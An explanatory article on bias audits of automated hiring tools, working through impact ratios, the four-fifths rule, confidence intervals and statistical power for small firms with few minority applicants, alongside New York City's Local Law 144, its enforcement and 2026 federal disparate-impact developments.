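# Bias audits on small firms' data: sample size, missing demographics and what a pass means

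## What a bias audit measures, and the small firm's problem

A bias audit compares how an automated decision tool treats groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts discrimination. Such tools rank résumés, score recorded interviews, or screen applicants for loans and flats. The firm or agency that uses a tool on real people is the deployer, and the company that built it is the vendor. An auditor divides the people in the tool's records by group and compares their results.

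The arithmetic of a bias audit is easy, but whether the result is conclusive depends on how many decisions the deployer has made and how many of the people affected have stated their race or sex. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, reported 368,536 applications in a single fiscal year in a public comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page. Many other firms screen a few hundred people a year, some of whom leave the demographic questions blank. The standard measures for both kinds of employer come from American hiring law.

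### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A bias audit starts with each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), 100 Hispanic women apply for a job and 40 get an interview after the tool screens them, so their selection rate is 40%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A ratio of 1 means the group advanced as often as the most selected group, and a ratio of 0.5 means it advanced half as often.

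The usual American threshold for impact ratios comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted together in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure puts one group at a disadvantage compared with another. The rule is a rule of thumb for choosing which procedures to examine more closely. A procedure may be lawful with a ratio of 0.7 or unlawful with a ratio of 0.9. In practice, though, people say that a tool has passed when every ratio is at least 0.8.

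A firm might screen 400 applicants in a year, of whom 300 are White, 40 are Black and 60 did not state their race. If its tool advances 90 White applicants, a selection rate of 30%, and 10 Black applicants, a rate of 25%, the impact ratio is 25 divided by 30, or 0.83, and the firm passes. If the tool had rejected one more Black applicant, the Black selection rate would have been 22.5% and the ratio 0.75, and the firm would have failed. The calculation leaves out the 60 applicants who did not state their race.

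So the verdict on a year of screening turns on a single decision about a single person.

### Outcomes and errors

The calculation above audits outcomes using only each applicant's group and the decision, so it doesn't measure how well the tool judges qualifications. A tool can advance two groups at equal rates while picking the ablest people from one and more or less random people from the other. The rates can also differ when the tool judges every qualified person alike, if a larger share of one group's applicants were qualified.

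An audit of errors compares, group by group, how often the tool rejects people who could have done the job and how often it advances people who could not. This also requires knowing whether each applicant was qualified, which employers seldom do. A firm learns how well the people it hired perform, but it learns almost nothing about how the people it rejected would have performed, and they include everyone who was wrongly rejected. An auditor can ask experienced recruiters to reread the rejected files, but the audit then measures the tool against the recruiters' judgment, which may have the same bias.

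The third fact also shrinks the sample. Suppose, for illustration, that half of each group in the example was qualified, and that the tool advanced 80 of the 150 qualified White applicants and 8 of the 20 qualified Black applicants. It then wrongly rejected 47% of the qualified White applicants and 60% of the qualified Black applicants. The 13-point gap looks serious, but each qualified Black applicant changes that group's rate by five points, so advancing two more would have cut the gap to about three points.

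Audits under New York City's law, the best-known bias audit mandate, cover only outcomes. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of that law, therefore uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead of the statutory "bias audit." In law, disparate impact occurs when a practice that appears neutral burdens one group more than another. It is one of several kinds of bias, and the city's audits check for it only by race and gender.

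### What forty applicants can show

The ratio of 0.83 describes last year exactly, since 10 of 40 and 90 of 300 applicants advanced. It is uncertain as a measure of how the tool tends to treat applicants like these, and so of what it will probably do next year. For that purpose, last year's applicants are a sample, which can mislead because of who happened to apply. Statisticians call this sampling error.

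A tool that gives every applicant, Black or White, a 30% chance of advancing will advance an average of 12 out of 40 Black applicants each year, but it will advance exactly 12 in only about one year in seven. In roughly three years out of four, it will advance 9 to 15. If the White rate stays at 30%, those numbers correspond to impact ratios from 0.75 to 1.25. The same tool could therefore fail the four-fifths rule in one year and appear to favor Black applicants in another, with no change to its code.

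An audit can therefore raise a false alarm, flagging a tool that treats the groups equally, or miss a tool that does not. A false alarm harms the deployer and the vendor, while a miss harms applicants, usually without their knowing it. Moving the threshold from 0.8 to another number makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely, so reducing both at once takes more data.

A confidence interval puts a size on the uncertainty. It is the range of true values compatible with the data at a stated level, by convention 95%. More precisely, if an auditor could rerun the year many times and compute a fresh interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the tool's true ratio. For an impact ratio the standard method works on the logarithm, whose standard error comes from the four counts:

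√(1/10 − 1/40 + 1/90 − 1/300) ≈ 0.288

Taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of the logarithm of 0.83 and converting back gives an interval from about 0.47 to 1.46. The formula is only a rough approximation when just ten Black applicants advanced, but refining it would not make the interval narrow.

At the low end of the range, the tool advances Black applicants at less than half the White rate. At the high end, it advances them at almost one and a half times the White rate. Ratios of 0.8 and 1 are both well within this range. The firm passed, but its data are not enough to show whether the tool needs urgent repair or treats everybody alike.

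Most of the interval's width comes from having only 40 Black applicants. Under the square root, the two terms for Black applicants add up to 0.075 and the two for White applicants to less than 0.008. If the firm had a million White applicants and the same 40 Black ones, the interval would still run from 0.49 to 1.43. A firm with 400 applicants on file can look large enough to audit and still have very little information about the group that prompted the audit.

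### Who must audit: New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required bias audits since July 2023 under Local Law 144 of 2021, which *Null Compliance* describes as the world's first law to require published algorithmic bias audits of commercial products. The law covers employers and employment agencies in the city that use an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer who gives the score the same weight as other criteria. Employers largely decide for themselves whether they are covered,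 as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out, so nobody has a full list of the firms that should be auditing.

A covered employer may not use the tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for or have a financial stake in the vendor or the employer. The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women or Asian men. If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor must also state how many of the people assessed are of unknown sex or race. The employer then posts the results on its website, with the number of applicants and the ratio for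 every category, and gives candidates ten business days' notice before it uses the tool on them.

New York City's rule does not set a ratio that employers must reach. A firm that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has met its duty to audit, though a plaintiff's lawyer could use that ratio as the starting point for a case. "Passing" an audit in New York means clearing a federal rule of thumb that the city's rule does not adopt as a standard.

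The rule does not exempt small employers or set a minimum number of applicants. While the city was drafting it, Holistic AI and retrain.ai submitted comments on sample size, which the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection lists on its page for the rule. Under the final text, a firm with too little historical data of its own can use other employers' data or test data. An auditor may also leave a category out of the impact ratios if the category makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still report the group's numbers.

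For the firm with 400 applicants, 2% is eight people. The audit would have to include a category of nine, and a different decision about one of them would change its selection rate by about 11 percentage points.

One of the city's worked examples shows how much a single applicant can change the results. An employer audits a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The highest scoring rate among the combined categories is 75%, shared by 16 Hispanic men and 4 men who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. The group of four makes up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor cannot leave it out. Three of the four scored above the median. If the fourth had too, the group's rate would have been 100%, and every other group would have been measured against it. The ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75 and the ratio for White men from 0.47 to 0.35, although the scoring rates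 of both groups would have stayed the same.

The larger example has the same weakness in its small groups. It pools more than 2,500 applicants from several employers, and its lowest ratio, 0.789, is for 17 Native American women, of whom the tool advanced 7. If it had advanced 8, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor could exclude this group under the 2% provision, but a small firm's auditor often cannot, because even a handful of people is more than 2% of a small pool.

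### How the city enforces it

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but few reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls were misdirected. An operator told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

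The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department maintains that it has no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it is hard to attribute such a large gap to differences of interpretation when both reviews covered the same documents. The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, Timko and Schmidt report. It declined to set up a process for seeking out violators on its own initiative.

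Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, which for a small firm could soon exceed the price of the audit, but the chance of paying them has so far been slight. Even a stricter inspector would check whether the firm hired an independent auditor, used proper data and posted the table. Our firm could pass all of those checks with its ratio of 0.83 and its 40 Black applicants.

Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI systems, as first passed, exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from several duties, on certain conditions. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect, and the 2024 text may not reflect the exemption as it stands at the end of 2026. Such an exemption spares a small firm an uninformative exercise but leaves its applicants with no check.

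### The federal position in December 2026

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a number. How much that number matters in court depends mostly on federal law, which has been changing all year.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Supreme Court read it to cover practices that are fair in form but discriminatory in operation, whatever the employer intended, and in 1991 Congress wrote a version of that doctrine into the statute. A disparate-impact case has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, and this is the only step at which an impact ratio is evidence. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative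 with less impact.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), rests on the claim that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. It would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, and it would make each step of a case harder for plaintiffs. They would have to prove that the specific practice, and nothing outside it, caused the disparity. Employers would need only a rational business purpose, and tests and background checks would count as job-related from the outset. Any alternative practice that plaintiffs proposed would have to serve the employer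 equally well, including on cost.

The argument about incentives applies to small samples. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven acted unlawfully when it threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates did better on it. The city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable. Suppose that our firm's ratio had been 0.75 and that a nervous manager had moved one more Black applicant forward because of race. The manager would have clearly discriminated in response to weak evidence of a different kind of discrimination. One can accept that point and still reject the opinion's conclusion, because the manager had other options, such as checking what the tool was measuring or gathering more data before acting.

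Former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes. They argue that since 1964 Title VII's text has covered practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is language about effects, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They also call disparate impact one of the few legal guardrails that make employers examine automated tools. The law firm notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or bind any court. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and state and local agencies can still enforce their own statutes.

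The 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, were still in effect when the Office of Legal Counsel wrote. Over the summer, the EEOC withdrew older guidance on affirmative action, not the Guidelines. The commission does plan to rescind its version of the Guidelines, and its published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal was going to the White House for review. No report of a final rule had surfaced by early December, so the rescission is best treated as pending. Even a final rule would not change the statute, and the commission says it would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. Auditors could still divide one selection rate by another and compare the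 result with 0.8, but the comparison would have less official backing.

Two less prominent items on the same agenda could matter more to anyone auditing a small firm. The commission proposes to stop requiring employers to keep records that would allow analysis of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. It also proposes to abolish the EEO-1 report, the yearly form on which private employers with 100 or more employees count their staff by race and sex. New York's rule takes its categories from that form. If these proposals are adopted, the city's rule will define its groups by reference to a form that no longer exists, and firms will have one less reason to ask applicants the demographic question that 60 of our 400 left blank.

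## How many decisions it takes to detect a disparity

The firm with 40 Black applicants could not tell from a year's data whether its tool advances them at half the White rate or at almost one and a half times that rate. It could have worked this out before hiring an auditor by calculating statistical power, the probability that a test detects a disparity of a given size when the disparity exists. Power depends on how many people are in each group, so the same formula can be used to find the number of decisions an audit needs for a chosen level of power. Statisticians usually plan for 80% power, which means the test would miss a real disparity of the given size one time in five.

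### From the standard error to a sample size

Each applicant either advances or doesn't. If a group's chance of advancing is p, the outcome for one applicant has a variance of p(1 − p), and the selection rate of n applicants has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The two groups consist of different people, so their variances add up. The square root of the sum is the standard error of the gap between the two selection rates, roughly the distance by which one year's observed gap will miss the tool's true gap:

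SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

If the true gap is zero, the observed gap will still be more than 1.96 standard errors away from zero in 5% of years. A test that flags only gaps larger than that has a false alarm rate of 5%, which is its significance level. If the true gap is d, the observed gaps scatter around d instead, and 80% of them are larger than d minus 0.84 standard errors. The test therefore reaches 80% power when that point coincides with the cut-off:

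d = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE

To get a sample size, write n₁ as s × n and n₂ as (1 − s) × n, where n is the total number of people and s is the first group's share of them. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ V₁/s + V₂/(1 − s) ] / d²

V₁ and V₂ are the groups' variances, p(1 − p). *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a slightly more general version, in which the auditor may set a tolerance, a gap small enough to accept. The denominator is then the square of the difference between the true gap and the tolerance.

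The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. An auditor who wants false alarms in only 1% of cases replaces 1.96 with 2.58 and needs about 50% more people. Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and requires about a third more. Singh and colleagues test for a gap in one direction only, against the group the auditor suspects is disadvantaged, yet they keep the two-sided value of 1.96. The one-sided value, 1.64, would require about a fifth fewer people, so their sample sizes are conservative.

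The size of the gap matters most because the formula squares it, so halving the gap quadruples the required sample. Disparities are therefore harder to detect in very selective tools, where the same impact ratio means a smaller gap. A group's variance also shrinks as its selection rate falls from 50% toward zero, which reduces the required sample a little, but the squared gap shrinks faster. Detecting an impact ratio of 0.70 takes about 364 people per group if the tool advances 30% of the more selected group. If it advances 3%, the gap is less than one percentage point, and detecting it takes about 4,800 people per group.

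A larger tolerance also increases the sample needed. With a tolerance of zero, the auditor tests whether the groups' rates differ at all. An auditor may want to show that the tool falls short of the four-fifths rule, which is a stronger claim. If White applicants advance at 30%, the rule allows a Black rate as low as 24%, so the tolerance is six points. A true gap of nine points exceeds that tolerance by only three, so the test needs nine times as many decisions as it would with a tolerance of zero.

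### Five years of applicants

Suppose the tool's true selection rates are 30% for White applicants and 21% for Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.70. The tool then rejects three in every ten Black applicants who would have advanced at the 30% rate.

An auditor would typically test for that gap with a pooled z-test, which calculates its cut-off as if both groups had the same selection rate, here about 29%. With 300 White and 40 Black applicants, the standard error under that assumption is 7.6 points, so the test flags gaps of more than about 15 points. The true gap is nine points, and observed gaps vary around it with a standard error of 7.0 points, so about 20% of them exceed 15. In about four years out of five, the firm's audit would miss a disparity that fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin.

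When the test does catch the disparity, the measured ratio exaggerates it. If the tool advances 90 of the 300 White applicants, the test flags a disparity only when six or fewer of the 40 Black applicants advance, an impact ratio of 0.50 at most. The firm's true ratio is 0.70, so with this little data the test can detect the disparity only in a year when chance makes it look much worse.

Reaching 80% power takes 364 people in each group:

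7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.1659) / 0.09² ≈ 364

Of the firm's applicants who state their race as Black or White, though, 88% are White and 12% are Black. Putting those shares into the formula raises the total to about 1,600 people, of whom about 188 are Black. The firm records 340 such applicants a year, because 60 of its 400 leave the question blank, so it needs 4.7 years of data. The pooled z-test does worse with groups this unequal and needs about 1,820 people, or a little over five years of data. If the auditor also wants to show that the gap exceeds the six points that the four-fifths rule allows, the formula gives about 14,400 people, or 42 years of data.

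Even over five years, the vendor will probably have updated the hiring tool and the firm will have advertised different jobs, so the early applicants will have faced a somewhat different tool from the later ones.

Most firms can't choose how many people apply, so it is often more useful to fix the number of applicants and calculate the minimum detectable disparity, which is the smallest true disparity that the test would detect with 80% power. The table below assumes a pooled z-test at the 5% level, a selection rate of 30% in the larger group, and our firm's ratio of 7.5 people in the larger group to every one in the smaller.

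| People in smaller group | People in larger group | Highest rate in smaller group that the test reliably detects as a disparity | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 | 4% | 26 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 300 | 11% | 19 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 750 | 17% | 13 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 3,750 | 24% | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 15,000 | 27% | 3 | 0.90 |

With 40 Black applicants, the firm can reliably detect a disparity only if its tool advances them at about a third of the White rate or less. The figure for 20 people is rough because, at a rate of 4%, the tool would usually advance one of them or none. Counting the possible outcomes one by one puts the detectable rate nearer 5%, which barely changes the conclusion.

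A test can reliably detect a ratio of 0.80, the four-fifths threshold itself, once the smaller group has about 500 people. Our firm would need twelve and a half years to get that many Black applicants. At NYU Langone Health, any group that made up just over half a percent of yearly applications would have 2,000 people.

### Why the smaller group sets the limit

As with the confidence interval for the impact ratio, most of the uncertainty comes from the 40 Black applicants. They account for 86% of the variance of the gap because the formula divides their variance by 40 and that of the White applicants by 300. Another 300 White applicants would raise the audit's power by less than one percentage point, while another 40 Black applicants would raise it from 20% to 35%. Even with unlimited White applicants, the audit would need about 160 Black applicants to reach 80% power by this formula.

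An auditor who can choose whom to include needs a smaller sample than one who takes applicants as they come. Singh and colleagues show that the sample is smallest when each group's share is proportional to its standard deviation. For rates of 30% and 21%, the standard deviations are 0.458 and 0.407, so the best split is 53% White and 47% Black, and the total falls from about 1,600 to 726. An even split needs only two or three more people than that, so equal groups are good enough unless the standard deviations differ a lot.

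Their example is a model that predicts from census survey answers whether a person earns more than $50,000. It predicts a high income for 44% of White people and 35% of Black people. Detecting that gap takes 855 people if the sample is divided between the two groups in the most efficient proportion. Black people make up about 7% of the data, so an auditor who drew people from it at random would need almost 3,400 by the same formula, about four times as many.

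A firm can't choose the split among its job applicants, as a survey designer easily can, but it can choose which files to reread. If our firm has the budget to reread 80 old files, it will learn more about a gap from all 40 Black applicants' files and 40 White applicants' files than from a random draw, which would include about nine Black applicants.

The formula requires a guess at each group's rate. Singh and colleagues suggest taking it from the model's training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot. They warn that a pilot can bias the final estimate, because its results determine how much more data the auditor collects, and they recommend combining the pilot's data with the main study's. They also advise treating any result as a rough approximation, which seems right because the formula squares the guessed gap between the rates.

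Some groups are so small that a test could not flag a disparity even if the tool rejected every member. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives these limits for a test at the 5% level. If a tool rejects 30% of people overall, a group of ten must have at least six rejections before the disparity is significant. If the tool rejects half of people overall, the group must have at least nine. If it rejects 90%, a group smaller than 35 cannot show a significant disparity even if the tool rejects everyone in it. This is because a tool that gives everybody a one-in-ten chance of acceptance will reject 35 people in a row about 2.5% of the time, and a two-sided test at the 5% level allows 2.5% on each side.

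Our firm's tool rejects about 70% of applicants, so the same reasoning puts the limit at 11 people. Under New York City's 2% provision, the published table would still include a ratio for a category of nine or ten people, and that ratio could be zero even if the tool rejected all of them by chance.

### Error rates need more people

So far the audit has compared selection rates, which are calculated from all applicants. An audit of errors might compare true positive rates, the share of qualified applicants in each group whom the tool advances. Singh and colleagues give the variance of a true positive rate as the usual p(1 − p) divided by the share of the group that is qualified. If half of the applicants are qualified, the variance doubles, and so does the sample needed to detect a gap of a given size. If a tenth are qualified, both grow tenfold.

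The income model shows the effect on real data. Its true positive rate is 79% for White people and 68% for Black people. Detecting this 11-point gap takes 1,379 people at the best split, about 1.6 times as many as detecting the gap in selection rates, even though that gap is smaller, at nine points.

Our firm has a similar problem. In the earlier illustration, in which half of each group was qualified, the true positive rates were 53% for White applicants and 40% for Black applicants. If those are also the tool's true rates, a test on one year's data has about a 20% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,050 applicants of known race, or six years of screening. This assumes that somebody has established whether each applicant was qualified.

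An error rate can rest on few people even when the dataset is large. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of how reproducible fairness audits are, compares error rates only for groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. That minimum is sensible, but it still allows very weak comparisons. In the study's diabetes data, one comparison of true positive rates by race rests on 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. If the rates are near 50%, such a comparison can reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. The smallest detectable gap is probably even larger, because the readmissions came from only 38 and 24 patients, and two stays by the same patient are not independent evidence. An employer has the same problem when one person applies for several jobs.

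An auditor can guard against this by calculating the limit from the smallest cell, meaning the smallest group that enters the comparison, and printing it next to the result. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, do this in an audit of simulated clinical risk models. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and compared error rates along 15 characteristics, such as race, insurance and age. For each characteristic they take the group with the fewest positive cases, call that number m, and calculate:

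minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √( 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / m )

The 0.3 is a reference rate they chose, and the 2 appears because the formula treats the comparison group as equally small. Race divided the patients into five groups, and the smallest had about nine positive cases, so the minimum detectable gap was 60 points. For combinations of race and insurance, the smallest cell had three positive cases, and the formula gave a minimum above 100 points, which is larger than any possible gap. The observed gap for age was 11 points, which was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, but the minimum detectable gap was 33 points. The audit was therefore too small to show whether the models treated old and young patients alike, though a reader who didn't see the 33-point figure would probably conclude that they did.

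The limit is cautious, however, and a gap below it can still be significant. Twelve of the 15 characteristics had observed gaps smaller than their minimum detectable gap, and Roy and colleagues call all twelve underpowered. Yet seven of the twelve had statistically significant gaps for every disease. This is partly because a gap is significant if it is 1.96 standard errors from zero, but reliably detectable only at 2.8. The formula also overstates the uncertainty when the comparison group is large. It gives a limit of 41 points for our firm's 20 qualified Black applicants, but accounting for the 150 qualified White applicants lowers the limit to about 33. Both limits are far above the firm's observed gap of 13 points.

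KAISEN uses simulated data, so its gaps are not evidence about real patients. Auditors can still apply its method to real data, because it needs only a count that every auditor has.

### What simulations of fair models show

A formula for an average year does not show how much the results of a perfectly fair model can vary. Researchers who study software for schools and universities have measured this with simulations, because their field often reports on groups of a few dozen students. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2025), in *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?*, simulated models that predict outcomes such as who will complete a course. They gave each student a true outcome and then flipped it with the same probability in both groups, so the model was equally accurate for both. The smaller group had between 10 and 4,000 members, out of a total of 1,000 or 10,000 students. They ran each combination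 of settings 100 times and recorded the middle 90% of the gaps between the groups.

When the smaller group had ten of the 1,000 students, with a 10% error rate and 30% positive cases, the gap in false positive rates ranged from −11.5 to +18.8 points. A false positive here is a student whom the model wrongly expects to complete the course. Only about seven of the ten students could be false positives, so each mistake moves the group's rate by about 14 points. With 500 of 10,000 students in the smaller group, the range narrowed to −1.9 to +2.8 points. The most extreme results came from false negatives when positive cases were rare. With ten students and 5% positive cases, the gap in false negative rates ranged from −12 to +90 points, because the group's rate depended on a single student.

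Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* that sample size itself biases such metrics in general, because a small group allows only a limited number of combinations of right and wrong answers. The problem is worst when the groups differ a lot in size.

Choi and colleagues first concluded that a model's error rate and the proportion of positive cases had no significant effect on how much the gaps varied. Their expanded journal version, *Beyond “Biased or Not”* (2026), reverses this conclusion. Its new evidence concerns the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is no better than guessing). For ten students with 10% positive cases, the AUC gap ranged from −0.56 to +0.40 for a weak model (an AUC of 0.6) and from −0.34 to +0.12 for a strong one (0.9). Raising the share of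 positive cases to 40% narrowed the weak model's range to between −0.23 and +0.29.

The conference paper's conclusion about error rates depended partly on which settings its charts showed. The charts compared error rates of 10% and 90%, and p(1 − p) is 0.09 for both, so the formula predicts equal variation. At an error rate of 50%, the spread should be about two-thirds wider. This also explains why the journal version found no steady increase in the variation of false positive and false negative rates as errors rose.

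They then tried their methods on a real dataset of 3,630 students, about two-thirds of them women. Their model wrongly predicted graduation for 68% of the women who dropped out and 62% of the men who did. The gap of 6.3 points had a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +15.3. They tested the model on 30% of the dataset, and only the dropouts count towards these error rates, which leaves about 210 women and 210 men, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 13 points.

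When collecting more data is impossible, Choi and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the existing data, with repeats, and seeing how much the result varies. This is a good way to measure uncertainty, particularly for the AUC, which has no simple formula. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because ten thousand resamples of the same 40 people still contain information about only those 40. They also note that collecting more data on marginalized groups can mean more surveillance of them, a possible harm that the power formula doesn't include.

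ABROCA, a popular measure of differences in accuracy between groups, is based on ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the share of positive cases that a model catches against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging changes. ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves. Because an area can't be negative, sampling error pushes the score up, and even a perfectly fair model will score above zero. Borchers and Baker, in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), found that with no true difference between the groups the median score was 0.08 on 100 test cases, 0.04 on 500 and 0.03 on 1,000. A researcher with 100 cases might therefore read 0.08 as mild bias when it is a typical score for a fair model.

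Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, used a randomization test for ABROCA because its scores didn't follow any of the standard distributions he tried. The researcher shuffles the group labels many times, recalculates the score after each shuffle, and counts how often the shuffled scores exceed the real one. To find the test's power, he simulated models with true AUC gaps from 0.02 to 0.20 and test sets of 100 to 2,000 cases.

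With 1,000 cases split evenly between the groups, the test reached 80% power only for AUC gaps of 0.1 or more, such as an AUC of 0.8 for one group and 0.7 for the other. A gap of 0.05 often needed well over 2,000 cases. When one group or one outcome made up 90% of the cases, power stayed low even with a gap of 0.1 and 2,000 cases. Our firm's pool is 88% White, which is close to that unbalanced setting, and the firm would need almost six years to collect 2,000 cases.

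He acknowledges that these are simulations with tidy data, and he doesn't say how large an AUC gap has to be before it matters to students. But missing records and messy data would generally make detection harder, so his sample sizes are more likely to be too low than too high.

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they divide people by several attributes at once. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines the resolution limit as the point at which statistical uncertainty exceeds the disparity an auditor is trying to measure. A developer who ignores this limit while training a model can make the model less accurate by trying to remove disparities that are only noise.

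### Outcomes that nobody records

A university eventually learns whether each of its students graduated, including those its model predicted would not, but an employer sees later performance only for the people it hires. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and having more applicants does not solve it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes cases where the outcome exists for everybody but the decision-maker can't see it from cases where it exists only if the decision is favorable, as with performance in a job that a rejected applicant never held. Calculating selection rates doesn't require outcomes, which is one reason audits like New York City's use them.

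The firm can't measure true positive rates from the people it hired, because the tool advanced all of them and so, in that data, appears never to have rejected a qualified person. The firm can calculate only how often the people its tool advanced turned out well, and it has very few cases for that. If it hires one in five of those who advance, it gains 18 White employees and two Black employees a year. At that pace, it would take 30 years to record outcomes for 60 Black employees.

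Those few outcomes also depend on who did the hiring. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a manager who holds Black applicants to a higher standard than White ones. The more biased the manager is, the fewer Black applicants get hired and enter the data. Those hired met a higher standard, so they tend to perform better, and an algorithm trained on their records will predict higher productivity for Black applicants in general. An audit that compares the performance of Black and White hires would be distorted in the same way, and could attribute to the tool a difference that the manager caused.

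A firm can also train a second model to predict how the rejected applicants would have performed, and calculate error rates from the predictions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* studies how to use such predictions to limit the true disparity. This may work for a large lender with many thousands of repaid and unpaid loans. Our firm would have only two Black employees a year in the second model's training data, and would then need to audit that model too.

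## What the four-fifths rule and significance tests do with small numbers

The firm with 40 Black applicants has too little data to detect most disparities, but its auditor will still reach a verdict, which depends on the rule used. When groups are small, the four-fifths rule flags many fair tools. Significance tests flag far fewer fair tools but also miss most biased ones.

### Error rates of the four-fifths rule

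Suppose the firm's tool gives every applicant a 30% chance of advancing. The number of Black applicants who advance then follows a binomial distribution with 40 trials, and the number of White applicants follows one with 300. The tool fails the four-fifths rule if the Black selection rate is below 0.8 times the White rate. Summing the probabilities of all pairs of counts that meet this condition gives 22%, so a fair tool fails in more than one year out of five.

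That counts only the years in which Black applicants seem to do worse. In another 17% of years, Black applicants do so much better by chance that the White impact ratio drops below 0.8. New York City's method divides each group's selection rate by the highest one, whichever group has it, so the auditor would publish a low ratio for one group or the other in nearly two years out of five.

A tool with true selection rates of 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.70, passes the four-fifths rule in 32% of years. A tool whose true ratio is exactly 0.80 fails about half the time.

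The rule raises even more false alarms when the tool is more selective. If both groups have a 10% chance of advancing and 30 of the 300 White applicants advance, the rule flags the tool when three or fewer Black applicants advance, which happens in 42% of years. But with 2,000 people in the smaller group and a 30% selection rate, a fair tool would almost never fail.

In *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, published soon after the agencies adopted the rule, Greenberg (1979) calculated the rule's error rates for samples from two and three groups and found that it would miss many cases of real discrimination and often flag fair procedures.

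Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers that select people in two stages, such as a test followed by an interview. In their first study, the majority and minority applicants had the same distribution of scores. With 200 applicants, 24 of them (12%) from the minority, the rule still indicated adverse impact 10% to 35% of the time when the selection rates were 30% or 10%. Our firm's minority group is somewhat larger, at 40 people.

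In Roth and colleagues' second study, which used realistic score differences between groups, an employer that gave a cognitive ability test and then a structured interview would fail the four-fifths rule about 75% of the time. These failures reflect real differences in scores, but the ratio can't show whether the test measures something the job requires. Roth and colleagues also report that the committee that first suggested the rule worried that significance testing would be too difficult for many of the people enforcing it. The EEOC then adopted the rule without simulating how it would work.

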